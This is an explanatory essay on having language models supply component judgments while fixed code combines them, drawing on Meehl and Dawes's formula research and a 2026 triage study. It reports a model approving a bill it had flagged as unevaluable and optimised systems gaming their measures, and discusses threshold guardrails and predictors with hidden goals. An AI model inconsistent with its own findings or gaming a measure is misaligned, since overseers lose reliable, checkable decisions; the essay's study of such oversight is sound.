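# Letting models judge and code decide: splitting AI decisions into elicited judgments and a fixed formula

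## What does it mean for a model to judge and code to decide?

A large language model is a program, trained on vast amounts of text, that can read a grant application, a medical bill or a payment record and answer questions about it. The simplest way to use one for a decision is to give it the file and ask what the decision should be. Some systems instead have the model answer several narrower questions about the case. Ordinary software then turns the answers into a decision, using a rule that people wrote beforehand and anyone can read.

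Each of the model's answers is a component judgment, which can be a score, a probability, or a yes/no finding. Elicitation is the procedure for getting these judgments, including the wording of the question and the scale. The aggregation rule is the formula that combines them. A holistic judgment is a single overall verdict with no stated formula behind it, and the design is meant to keep any such verdict from the model from determining the decision.

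Suppose a city has money for community projects and more applicants than it can pay for. A model reads each application and scores it from 0 to 100 on three attributes: need, feasibility, and cost realism, meaning whether the budget is believable. The council has set weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a funding line of 60. One application scores 80, 40 and 70. The code computes

0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 70 = 40 + 12 + 14 = 66

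and the city funds it. The model had no say in how much feasibility should count against need, and it did not have to know where the line was.

### Two neighbouring designs

In the first alternative, the model makes the decision itself. The city would paste in the application and the guidelines and ask whether to fund the application. The model can give reasons, and they may mention all three attributes, but its verdict doesn't have to follow from them. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (Hölter, Geis and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which a model checked a whole bill in one go. The model marked one item as having no entry in the fee catalogue, which should have made the bill impossible to evaluate, but then approved the bill. In the divided version, with the same model, software looked up the item and returned the right outcome.

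In the second alternative, the model only writes the rules, and code applies them. Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, used this approach for venture capital, where investors want to know which company founders will succeed. They showed a model 120 founder profiles, half of them successful, and asked for 30 yes/no rules written as short pieces of Python code. One rule checks whether a founder attended a top-50 university and has already sold a company or taken one public. The code then ran on all 4,500 founders in the benchmark with no further calls to the model. The researchers aimed to keep rules that matched between 1% and 50% of founders and whose matches succeeded more often than the 9% base rate. A logistic regression, a standard statistical method that learns a weight for each rule, combined the remaining rules. After a second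 round of rule-writing to fill gaps, 37.5% of the founders the system selected had succeeded, compared with 30.0% for GPT-4o when asked directly.

Those figures probably overstate the method's performance a little. The researchers filtered the rules using all 4,500 founders before they cross-validated the classifier, so they had already used the founders in each test set to choose the rules. The most striking rule of the second round, about cybersecurity experience, matches 0.38% of founders, or about 17 people, which is below the paper's own minimum. The final system also scores slightly below GPT-4o on the paper's combined measure, which is hard to reconcile with its equal recall and higher precision.

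Still, generated code is attractive for data that already sits in neat fields, because it gives the same founder the same answer every time, at almost no cost. But it cannot read a job description, as Mahesh and colleagues acknowledge, or tell from a grant application whether the plan is feasible. When the evidence is prose, a person or a model has to interpret each case, and the divided design is suited to that work. It requires more calls to the model and introduces some instability, since a model may answer the same question about the same case differently on different days.

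### Four ways to combine the judgments

The grant formula is a weighted sum, also called an additive rule. *Doc2AHP* (2026) applies the same idea to larger problems by arranging criteria in a weighted tree, following an older decision method called the analytic hierarchy process. A model writes a rationale and a rating for each option on each of the lowest-level criteria, and a fixed function converts the text into a number. Weighted sums allow compensation, so the application's 80 on need made up for its 40 on feasibility. That may be what the council wants, or it may be a mistake. Adding scores is legitimate only under certain conditions, which can't be checked from the scores alone.

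If-then rules with vetoes block that kind of trade. If the council refuses anything below 50 on feasibility, the same application fails, whatever its total. Hölter and colleagues built their billing checker this way. Code checks quantity limits and forbidden combinations of items. For each billed item, the model judges whether the doctor's notes support it, contradict it, or leave out something the catalogue requires. These findings are ranked in a fixed order and the worst one determines the outcome, so a single contradiction rejects the whole bill. Another rule discards any finding of support or contradiction unless the model quotes words that appear in the notes.

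The divided design produces a record that is easy to follow, but its effect on accuracy was mixed. On 36 invented cases, two of the four models agreed with the reference answers more often under this design than when they checked the whole bill themselves, and two agreed less often, with one falling from 35 correct to 28. The quotation rule contributed to the errors. Across the runs, it removed 21 findings, 19 of which were correct. In one case, the notes stated that an examination had not taken place. The model correctly reported a contradiction but supplied no quotation, so the bill came back as "not evaluable" instead of rejected. One run per model on so few cases is not enough to rank the designs, but the results show that a strict rule can discard correct judgments and that the log lets readers see when this happens.

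Bayes' rule suits questions of fact, where the judgments are about evidence. It starts from a prior, the odds before anyone looks at the case, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. The ratio is how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose 60% of the city's past projects finished on time, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1. A signed lease is twice as likely among projects that finish on time as among those that don't, so the odds rise to 3 to 1. A previous overrun is a third as likely, so the odds fall to 1 to 1, a probability of 50%.

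This division of labour predates language models. *Probabilistic information processing systems* (Edwards, Phillips and colleagues, 1968) proposed that people estimate the likelihood ratios and a computer multiply them, because people who combined the evidence themselves tended to revise their opinions too little. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human with a language model. The system shows the model one item of evidence at a time, hiding the other items and the running total. For multiple-choice questions, the model labels how strongly the item supports each answer, and a fixed scheme turns the labels into likelihoods.

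The method raised the headline accuracy score for all five models tested, by 3.6 to 18.1 points, compared with having the model read all the same evidence and forecast in one step. In a closer study of one subset, it also cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.184 to 0.088. The multiplication assumes that the items of evidence are independent given the answer, which is false when two web pages quote the same report. Chen and colleagues therefore keep only one item from each common source. Without that step, the gap rose to 0.158. Removing the prior did more harm, lowering the headline score below that of the one-step forecast.

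The last of the common rules compares a single probability with a decision threshold, which depends on how many times worse one error is than the other. If an action has probability *p* of doing harm, and letting a harmful action through is *r* times as bad as stopping a harmless one, blocking is the better choice when *p* × *r* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* exceeds 1/(1 + *r*). If letting a harmful action through is 99 times as bad, the code should block anything above 1%. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that capable models state informative probabilities, but their own choices need not match the threshold written in their instructions, which is a reason to leave this comparison to code.

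*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a predictor with a threshold as a guardrail for AI agents, systems that plan and act on their own. The predictor is called a Scientist AI because it would be trained to explain the world without having goals to pursue in it. When an agent proposes an action, the guardrail first works out the plausible readings of a safety rule, since "do no harm" can mean several things. It then estimates the probability that the action violates at least one of those readings, and rejects the action if the estimate is above the threshold. People decide how much risk to accept. Bengio and colleagues suggest adapting existing language models as guardrails in the short term, though they concede that these are not perfectly reliable.

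Even with accurate estimates of harm, a guardrail can fail if its threshold is too high. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) tested early versions in a toy setting with 10,000 simulated episodes. A guardrail given the true harm probabilities kept deaths near zero when the threshold was low enough, but its death rate was high at a threshold of 0.1, presumably because small permitted risks add up over an episode.

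A follow-up paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), moves all the deciding into explicit code that surrounds the predictor and that auditors can read. The code withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much compared with giving no answer. The paper also gives a proof, under stated assumptions, that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous behind this guardrail. The proof covers hidden goals inside the predictor, but not harm from mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, which are the main concern in most everyday uses of the design.

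### What overseers want from the split

The most obvious advantage is that people set the values in public. Whether need should count for half of a grant decision is a political question. In the city's scheme, the council answers it by publishing a weight. Choosing good weights is hard, but residents can see a bad one and object to it. If a model made the whole decision, it would weigh need afresh in each case, and nobody could look up how much need had counted.

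Engineers can also check each part separately. For example, they can test whether the feasibility scores agree with those of experienced reviewers without changing the funding line. Much of a task may not need a model. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned shift logs from industrial sites into structured summaries. Every summary was well formed, but none contained all the required sections. The team went through the output field by field and found that more than half the fields had a single correct value already in the log. They had software copy those values and used the model only for the remaining fields. If the model returned its own value for a copied field, the software kept the original and logged the attempt. After some repairs, every summary had its required sections, but the test covered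 only 15 synthetic logs and measured whether sections were present, not whether the model's classifications were right.

Some pricing and finance systems divide the work in a similar way. *Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions* (2026) describes a travel-pricing system in which the model only extracts information and picks among set options, while a separate engine does all the arithmetic and staff can override it at several points. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026) recommends "Predict with the LLM, calculate with code, decide with the human", so the formula's output is advice to the person who makes the decision.

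With the three scores on file, anyone can also replay the decision, either recomputing the 66 or seeing what other weights would have produced. In the forecasting system of Chen and colleagues, a user can delete one item of evidence and rerun the calculation to learn how much that item moved the forecast. This works only if the system stores the judgments, because asking the model to score the application again is a new elicitation and may produce different scores.

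All of this assumes that the visible formula makes the decision. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026) audited a system for detecting illicit Bitcoin transactions, in which language models investigate a case and write a justification citing the regulations. A separate fixed rule, based on a wallet score, could flag a case without going through the judge model. Someone who read only the justification would be studying the wrong component. The rule was ordinary code, so letting code decide does not help overseers unless they know which code is being used.

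### Factored cognition and process supervision

In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, the idea goes back to factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can break tasks into small and mostly independent subtasks. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) credits this hypothesis to Andreas Stuhlmüller in 2018. Stuhlmüller's organisation, Ought, used it to argue for a way of building AI. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) contrasts two ways of supervising a system. Under outcome supervision, developers adjust the whole system until its final results score well. Under process supervision, they check whether each step is the right thing to do. Engineers relied on process in a similar way when they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work. They had no earlier launches of the same telescope to learn from,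 but they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it.

Ought gave two reasons for preferring process. Some decisions, such as long-range policy, produce no usable outcome data for decades. And a system that developers optimise for a measured outcome will eventually raise the measure by whatever means are easiest, including bad ones. Ought's main example, reviewing scientific literature, includes a small aggregation rule that vetoes any study that does not get a yes to every one of several questions. Factored cognition is looser than the design described here, because a model may still write the final synthesis, while this design requires the last step to be code.

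The early evidence was encouraging but narrow. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) split three tasks in reading research papers into steps and compared the results with those from simpler prompts. Accuracy at describing the placebo in a clinical trial rose from 25% to 65%, and the other two tasks also improved. But the developers also checked each failing step against known answers and fixed it, partly by rewording prompts, so the gains came from this work as well as from the splitting. In mathematics, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* found that a model trained to score solutions was more reliable when it was trained with feedback on individual steps, but left open whether this would hold in other fields.

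Ought also saw that if developers train a whole system to improve one overall measure, its meaningful parts gradually stop matching their labels. For example, a "feasibility" score may no longer measure feasibility after training has tuned it to make the funding decisions look good, even though the council's published formula and weights haven't changed.

Ordinary error can do similar damage without any such training. Suppose the model overrated the application's need by 13 points and the right score was 67. The correct total would then be 59.5, and the city has funded a project it should have rejected under its own rule. The same 13-point error on cost realism would have shifted the total by 2.6 and left the decision unchanged. In both cases the weights are public, the arithmetic is right, and every replay returns 66. The case for the split therefore depends on whether open values, separate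 checks and replay are still useful when the judgments going into the formula are wrong.

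## When does a formula beat the expert who supplies its inputs?

Psychologists were feeding fallible judgments into formulas decades before language models existed. A clinician who makes a forecast about a patient first collects information, by interviewing the patient or reading a test, and then combines it into a prediction, such as whether the patient will respond to treatment. The American psychologist Paul Meehl focused on the second step in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviewed roughly 20 studies comparing clinicians with statistical formulas. According to Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians in every study.

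Jack Sawyer's 1966 review separated the two jobs more fully, classifying methods by both how they gathered information and how they combined it. His scheme covered formulas that used a clinician's impressions as well as clinicians who worked from test scores. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) summarise such reviews as finding that how information is combined matters more than how it is gathered, and that people are better at gathering it than at combining it.

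Meehl also set conditions for a fair comparison, restated in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993). The clinician and the formula should work from the same data. The formula should also be tested on cases that weren't used to set its weights, because a formula with enough weights will fit a small sample partly by luck.

### The Hodgkin's study

A 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn comes closest to the design in which a model judges and code decides, because the same experts supplied both the formula's inputs and an overall judgment. Pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was fatal at the time. They rated each slide on nine features they considered relevant to severity, then rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long each had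 lived.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that the doctors' overall ratings had correlations with survival time that were close to zero, some of them in the wrong direction. But the doctors' separate ratings did predict survival when they were combined by a regression, which finds the weights that best fit known outcomes. The doctors had seen relevant information in the slides but lost it when they combined their observations into an overall rating.

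A regression with nine weights to fit could find some relation by chance, so it matters whether Einhorn tested it on new cases. The 1979 account doesn't mention such a test. Dawes and colleagues write that the formulas were "first developed and then validated", and elsewhere in the same chapter they use validation to mean a test on data that wasn't used to set the weights. So the result probably held for new patients, though they call the relation modest. They also note that the doctors could see features of the slides that none of the nine ratings recorded, which should have favoured the doctors.

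Still, the comparison was a little uneven, because the regression's weights were fitted to survival times while the doctors rated severity, which is not quite the same as time left to live. A city that funds community projects has no comparable record of outcomes, since it never learns what the rejected projects would have achieved.

A formula can correct the way an expert combines separate ratings, but this helps only if the ratings contain useful information. In Pennsylvania, parole interviewers rated prisoners on four points, including the risk of future crime and the potential for assault. A 1982 study followed the released prisoners for a year, and about a quarter of them failed on parole. Dawes and colleagues report that none of the interviewers' ratings predicted the outcomes the study examined, and that the largest correlation was 0.06. A formula using the type of offence, the number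 of convictions and recent violations of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22. No choice of weights would have done much for the interviewers' ratings, because they apparently contained little information about those outcomes.

### Equal weights against judges

Einhorn's formula had to be fitted to known outcomes. Dawes tested how well a formula could do without them, using what he called improper linear models, whose weights are not chosen to best fit the outcomes. The simplest gives every input the same weight. The user converts each input to a standard score (its distance from the average in standard deviations), reverses the sign of the score if a high value is a bad sign, and adds the scores. Without the conversion, a test score near 700 would outweigh a grade average near 3.5.

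Dawes brought together five comparisons. The figures are correlations between predictions and what actually happened.

| What was predicted | Average judge | Formula imitating the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from personality-test scores | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
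| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

A correlation of 0 means the predictions have no straight-line relation to the outcomes, and 1 means they line up perfectly. Squaring it gives the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 0.33 corresponds to about 11% and 0.60 to 36%. If predictions and grades both follow a bell curve, a judge with a correlation of 0.33 can pick which of two random students will get the better grades about 61% of the time, and the equal-weight formula, with a correlation of 0.60, about 70% of the time.

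The column of imitations gives results for regressions that were trained to reproduce a judge's own predictions and then replaced the judge. The imitations did better than the average judge in all five comparisons. Dawes at first attributed this to consistency, because the formula kept the judge's policy but dropped the effects of headaches, boredom and the previous application. Then he had an assistant generate 10,000 formulas for each task with random weights, fixing only their signs. On average these formulas did about as well as the imitations, and in his 1972 paper he wrote of his earlier explanation, "I was wrong." The judges' particular weights had added little, and most of the benefit came from applying any weights with the right signs to every case in the same way. Rough weights often suffice because formulas whose weights have the same signs tend to rank cases similarly.

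The formula's five wins in the table are weaker evidence than they appear. The second and third rows cover the same 90 students. In the row on faculty ratings, the admissions committee's 0.19 comes from only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale from year to year. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.24 to 0.56, which includes the formula's 0.48. The grades study is better evidence, since none of the 80 Illinois judges beat equal weights. In the psychiatric study, 5 of the 29 clinicians beat equal weights, though none beat the fitted weights.

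Loan officers came closer to an exception. In a 1976 study, 43 of them judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right 74% of the time on average, against 72% for the formulas built to imitate them. Another psychologist, Lewis Goldberg, reanalysed the data after rescaling some badly skewed financial ratios, and most of the formulas then beat the officers they were modelled on. Dawes adds that a single ratio, assets to liabilities, would have got 80% right. Putting the inputs into a form that suits a simple formula also takes a kind of expertise.

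Correlation also ignores any error that moves every case by the same amount, so a model that rated need 13 points too high on every application would still correlate perfectly with the right scores. That error wouldn't matter to a city that funds the ten best applications, but a city that funds every application scoring above 60 would pay for projects it should refuse. Dawes replied to critics of the measure that most social choices involve picking the better options from a set. That is fair for graduate admissions, but a good correlation is not enough for the many systems that now use language models and apply a fixed threshold.

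### How large the advantage is

In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 studies from many fields. Meehl put the share that favoured clinicians at no more than 5%, in a later preface to his book quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Many of the other studies were close to ties, though, and Grove and colleagues put the average gain in accuracy from using a formula at about 10%.

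Kuncel and colleagues looked only at hiring and university admissions, using 25 samples from 17 studies. Formulas' predictions had an average correlation of 0.44 with job performance, compared with 0.28 for predictions by experts who combined the data in their heads. Formulas also predicted training results better (0.31 to 0.16), although that comparison is based on just 188 people. Their lead was smaller for university grades (0.58 to 0.48) and promotion (0.42 to 0.36), and the two methods were nearly level on other academic measures, such as finishing a degree.

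These estimates assume an employer with enough data to get the weights about right. Kuncel and colleagues also calculated the results for an employer who fitted the weights on one sample and reused them on new applicants. The formula's figure for job performance fell to 0.40, still well ahead of the experts', but its advantage disappeared for promotion and for the other academic measures. In one sample of 38 graduate students, faculty ratings beat the formula by 0.74 to 0.54. The formula usually wins, but its margin depends a lot on the task.

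Kuncel and colleagues think the formula most likely wins because experts weigh information inconsistently. A recruiter may count past achievements heavily for one candidate and lightly for the next. This would be fine if the recruiter were responding to a real difference between the candidates, but earlier research found almost no predictive value in the part of experts' judgments that a simple weighted sum couldn't reproduce. In many of the studies, the experts had more information than the formula.

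### Edwards's machines for weighing evidence

In the 1960s, Ward Edwards's group proposed systems in which people judge likelihood ratios and a computer multiplies them. These systems grew out of studies of how people change their minds. In a typical experiment, one bag of poker chips is 70% red and 30% blue, and another is 30% red and 70% blue. The experimenter picks a bag by tossing a coin and draws 12 chips, returning each one before the next draw. Eight are red and four are blue. The participant then estimates how likely it is that this is the mostly red bag.

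Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip by 3/7. Four of the reds cancel the four blues, which leaves (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. People usually answer between 70% and 80%. They understand which way the evidence points and roughly how much one chip should change the odds, but they don't multiply the effects of the chips together.

In a medical version of Edwards's design, a doctor would give a ratio for each symptom but not an overall diagnosis. Nobody would have to choose weights separately, as the city council does, because each ratio already determines how much its symptom counts.

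However, consistent errors grow faster under multiplication than under addition. If an expert overstates every ratio by half, the odds after eight items are about 26 times too high. The computer also double-counts related items, such as two symptoms of the same underlying process. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (1992) examined this problem in a later system that helped pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases. One version treated all the pathologist's observations as independent, though its developers knew they were not, and another represented the links among them. The evaluation found that representing the links was worth the extra work.

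### The Denver bullet

In the studies described so far, everyone agreed on what to predict. Public decisions also involve disagreements about values, and Dawes describes a case from Denver in which Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman used a formula to keep those disagreements separate from the predictions.

In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard round-nosed bullet with a hollow-point one. They argued that the old bullet too often failed to stop a person from shooting back. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that the new bullet would cause far worse injuries and amounted to the outlawed "dum-dum" bullet. Each side brought in ballistics experts. Because the debate was about which bullet to buy, politicians made claims about ballistics and the experts gave advice on policy.

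Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, without naming any bullet. Their answers yielded three attributes: how likely a bullet was to stop someone from returning fire, to cause serious injury, and to harm bystanders. The ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each attribute, without having to say which attribute mattered most. The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights and added up the scores.

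The ratings showed that stopping power depended mostly on the width of the entry wound, while injury and danger to bystanders depended on how deep the bullet went. A more effective bullet therefore didn't have to be more harmful, though both sides of the public argument had talked as though it did. The highest-scoring bullet stopped people more effectively than the standard one, and was less likely to injure them than either the standard bullet or the hollow-point bullet that the police had recommended. The city council and the other parties accepted it, and the police adopted it.

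Most of the progress seems to have come from asking the right people the right questions, rather than from the formula. Dawes notes that only eight bullets were in serious contention, because every other bullet was no better than one of these on stopping power or harm, and worse on at least one. Any sensible set of weights would have picked one of the eight. The equal weights also weren't as neutral as they looked. The ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so the rule in effect counted harm twice and stopping power once. Denver might have chosen that balance anyway, but the word "equal" doesn't suggest it. The adoption shows that the parties could agree on the result, but not whether fewer people got hurt.

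### Facts that the formula leaves out

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to formulas. Suppose a formula correctly predicts, most weeks, that a professor will go to the cinema, but this week he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows that should ignore the formula, and no designer would have thought to include a variable for broken legs. In the city's grant scheme, the equivalent might be an applicant whose building burned down last week but whose application still scores 66, so the code still funds it.

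Letting an expert see the formula's answer and correct it made the results worse in the few settings where researchers had tried this by 1993, Dawes and colleagues report. Clinicians who had a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis did worse than the rule alone. In another experiment, people guessed which baseball players had won a Most Valuable Player award, after learning that the candidate from the higher-placed team had won 70% of the time. Always choosing that candidate would have produced 14 correct answers. People who knew a lot about baseball and people who didn't both averaged fewer, and the knowledgeable group did worse, apparently because they used the rule less.

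Dawes secretly tested the admissions committee at Oregon. He told his colleagues that a cut-off on grades and test scores had removed the weakest applicants, but he passed along anyone below it who seemed to have some special strength. Nobody noticed, and nobody rated any of these applicants highly enough to give them a chance of admission, because there was always someone above the cut-off with a comparable strength. Dawes also makes the moral point that an exception for one applicant takes a place from another, whose own special talents nobody looked for.

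These results suggest that people see far more broken legs than there are. They don't show that experts should ignore a real one, and none of the experiments limited experts to rare and decisive facts. Doctors have beaten formulas in a few medical studies. In the ones that Dawes and colleagues discuss, the doctors had examined the patients, while the formula had only part of the information. In one, a specialist did better than a scoring system for critically ill patients, although a later version of the system was better than such judgment at predicting which patients would leave hospital alive. Swets, Dawes and Monahan accept in *Better Decisions through Science* (2000) that formulas may work best as second opinions in clinical medicine and weather forecasting.

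An override seems most defensible when the expert can name a fact that the formula never received, such as a fire at the applicant's building. A feeling that the applicant is more impressive than the scores imply probably wouldn't qualify. Kuncel and colleagues suggest keeping adjustments small and writing down the reason for each, so that someone can check later whether they helped.

### Scoring the parts, then judging the whole

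Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, but he still defended a final human judgment. In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019) recommend the mediating assessments protocol. Decision-makers first choose a handful of attributes to assess. They then have each one scored separately on the evidence, if possible without reference to the others. They discuss the decision as a whole only after they have all the scores.

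Suppose a company board is considering buying a competitor. Each chapter of the background report covers one topic, such as hidden liabilities, and ends with a rating of how strongly the evidence in that chapter favours the deal. The board reviews the ratings one by one and holds back general opinions until the end, to limit the halo effect, the tendency of an overall impression to pull separate ratings in the same direction. The board then votes without using a formula. Kahneman and colleagues advise against giving the ratings explicit weights, partly because executives reject them and partly because a fixed formula leaves no room for experienced people to consider how the factors interact.

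In 1956, Kahneman redesigned recruit interviews for the Israeli army. Interviewers had been giving each recruit one overall rating, which predicted little. He had them score six traits instead, and a plain average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old ratings. An intuitive rating made after the six scores was also useful, and the trait scores and this rating together predicted performance best.

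That is a good reason to ask for an overall impression at the end, but a weaker reason to let the impression decide, because the impression and the other scores predicted best when combined. The army result fits just as well with a formula that treats the late impression as a seventh score. There is less evidence for business decisions. A venture capital firm that adopted the protocol reported that it saved time and improved several investments, but Kahneman and colleagues say that measurable effects will take years to appear.

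A board that votes remains answerable for the result, an advantage of the protocol that accuracy figures don't measure. But overseers can no longer reproduce the decision. They can see that the board gave the company a poor score on hidden liabilities and bought it anyway, but they have to rely on the board's own explanation of why.

### From experts to language models

Kuncel and colleagues attribute much of the formula's advantage to the inconsistency of human judges, who get tired and treat similar cases differently. A language model can also be inconsistent, but it doesn't get tired, and its errors may be more systematic. If a model overrates every confidently written application, it will do so in each component score, and adding up the scores will preserve the mistake. If the model is less noisy than a human judge, a formula also has less noise to remove. Experiments on models are therefore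 needed to find out whether splitting a judgment reduces their errors.

The human studies also used different kinds of inputs from those a model supplies. Most of the formulas in Dawes's table used grades and test scores that were already on file. Einhorn's doctors had to interpret what they saw, but they were specialists rating features they had chosen themselves. A model that scores "feasibility" from a grant application is already combining facts about staff, budget and schedule in a way that nobody has written down. Dawes and colleagues admit that coding information is hard to separate from integrating it, even for people. A component that is too broad becomes a small holistic judgment, with the weaknesses the formula was supposed to remove.

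A pathologist who gives a high rating to a feature of a slide presumably believes the feature is there and would act on that belief if the patient were hers. Anyone using a language model's ratings needs to check both assumptions.

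## Do language models act on the probabilities they state?

Probabilities are the easiest ratings to check in this way, because the threshold rule from the guardrail example shows which action should follow from them. It applies to any yes/no decision, such as whether to send a patient to an emergency department, and works with a separate cost for each error. A false alarm sends someone who didn't need to go, at a cost of c_FP (FP stands for false positive). A miss keeps at home someone who did need to go, at a cost of c_FN (false negative). For a patient with probability *p* of needing emergency care, sending them is the better choice when the expected cost of a miss is higher than that of a false alarm:

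*p* × c_FN > (1 − *p*) × c_FP

which rearranges to

*p* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The threshold depends only on the ratio c_FN / c_FP, which is the *r* in the guardrail's 1/(1 + *r*). If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless visit, the threshold is 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11, or about 9%. A patient with a 20% chance of needing emergency care should then go, because the expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2 from staying at home and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from going. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 50% and the same patient should stay at home.

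The severity of each kind of error should affect only the threshold for acting. If missing an illness were ten times worse, that should change who is sent to hospital, but not the estimated probability that anyone is ill. A model can therefore go wrong by changing its stated probability when given the severity of the errors, or by choosing an action that doesn't fit the probability it stated. Researchers often call the stated probability a belief, though they observe only the model's text.

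### The emergency-triage study

In 2026 Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool built on an OpenAI model, on written descriptions of patients. In more than half of the clear emergencies, it failed to send the patient to hospital. It told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis or impending respiratory failure to see a doctor within a day or two. The model may have failed to recognise the emergencies, or it may have recognised them but behaved as though a needless visit were a more serious mistake than a missed emergency. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) reused the cases in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* to test the second explanation.

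Each model answered two questions in separate conversations, so that neither answer could influence the other. The first question gave the patient's description and asked for the probability, from 0 to 1, that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs or any decision. The second gave the same description and asked whether the patient should go to the emergency department, yes or no. The test covered six models, each at three reasoning settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. One of the six was GPT-5-mini, which ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on.

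The main analysis used 576 of the 960 original cases, of which 64 were emergencies and 512 were not. It left out 384 cases that physicians considered urgent but were not sure required an emergency department. A broader analysis counted these 384 as emergencies and added 288 textbook cases, which gave 640 emergencies among 1,248 cases. The cases are less varied than these counts suggest, because each description appears in 16 versions that change details such as the patient's race and sex. The 64 emergencies in the main analysis come from only four descriptions.

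The probabilities ranked patients very well on these cases. The chance that a randomly chosen emergency had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency was 0.95 to 0.99 for the four models shown at high reasoning, compared with 0.5 for guessing. On the broader set it was 0.88 to 0.94. Yet ChatGPT Health had caught only 48% of the emergencies, while sending about 10% of the other patients to hospital. The other models, given no instructions about how serious each kind of error was, caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and sent 12% to 28% of the other patients to hospital.

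Yamin and colleagues then inferred a cost ratio from each model's decisions. They fitted a curve relating its yes/no decisions to its stated probabilities and found the probability at which it became more likely than not to send the patient. A threshold of *t* implies a cost ratio of (1 − *t*)/*t*, so a model that starts sending patients at 25% acts as if a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm. When nobody specified the costs, the inferred ratios moderately or strongly favoured catching emergencies. They varied between models and between reasoning settings of the same model, so a hospital that switched to a cheaper setting could unknowingly change its triage policy.

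Models could also follow a ratio given in the prompt, some better than others. The researchers tried seven ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1, and calculated the ratio implied by the models' decisions for each. GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning on followed the stated ratio closely over most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. With reasoning off, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded to the ratio. The Claude models adjusted in the right direction but too little, especially at the extremes. Stating the threshold instead of the costs made little difference.

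When told that a miss was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, GPT-5-mini caught roughly 50% more of the emergencies in the main analysis, with no increase in needless referrals. This supports the view that ChatGPT Health's poor record was largely due to an unstated weighting of misses against false alarms, but that weighting can't explain all of it. Lowering a referral threshold normally reduces misses but adds false alarms, and how many it adds depends on how well the probabilities rank patients. At ChatGPT Health's false-alarm rate, GPT-5-mini's probabilities should have caught more emergencies than the tool did. Perhaps the tool didn't weigh the two errors consistently. Yamin and colleagues couldn't check, because the version that failed the test is no longer available and OpenAI hasn't disclosed the instructions it ran under.

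### Moving the threshold into code

A hospital that wants a 10:1 ratio can write it into the prompt and rely on the model to apply it, or it can ask the model only for a probability and have code compare that with a threshold of 1/11. The code applies the threshold exactly, but 1/11 is the right threshold only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 9% of the patients given a 9% probability need emergency care. Most of the models in the triage study were poorly calibrated.

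Yamin and colleagues' remedy is to choose the threshold using cases that the hospital's doctors have reviewed. Suppose a model says 30% for patients of whom only 9% need emergency care. Applying a threshold of 1/11 directly to the model's estimates would send far too many people to hospital. Instead, the hospital tries every threshold on the reviewed cases, counts ten points for each miss and one for each false alarm, and keeps the threshold with the lowest total. With enough cases, the threshold will settle near 30%, which compensates for the model's error without correcting its estimates. The method works whenever the estimates are consistently distorted but still rank patients in the right order.

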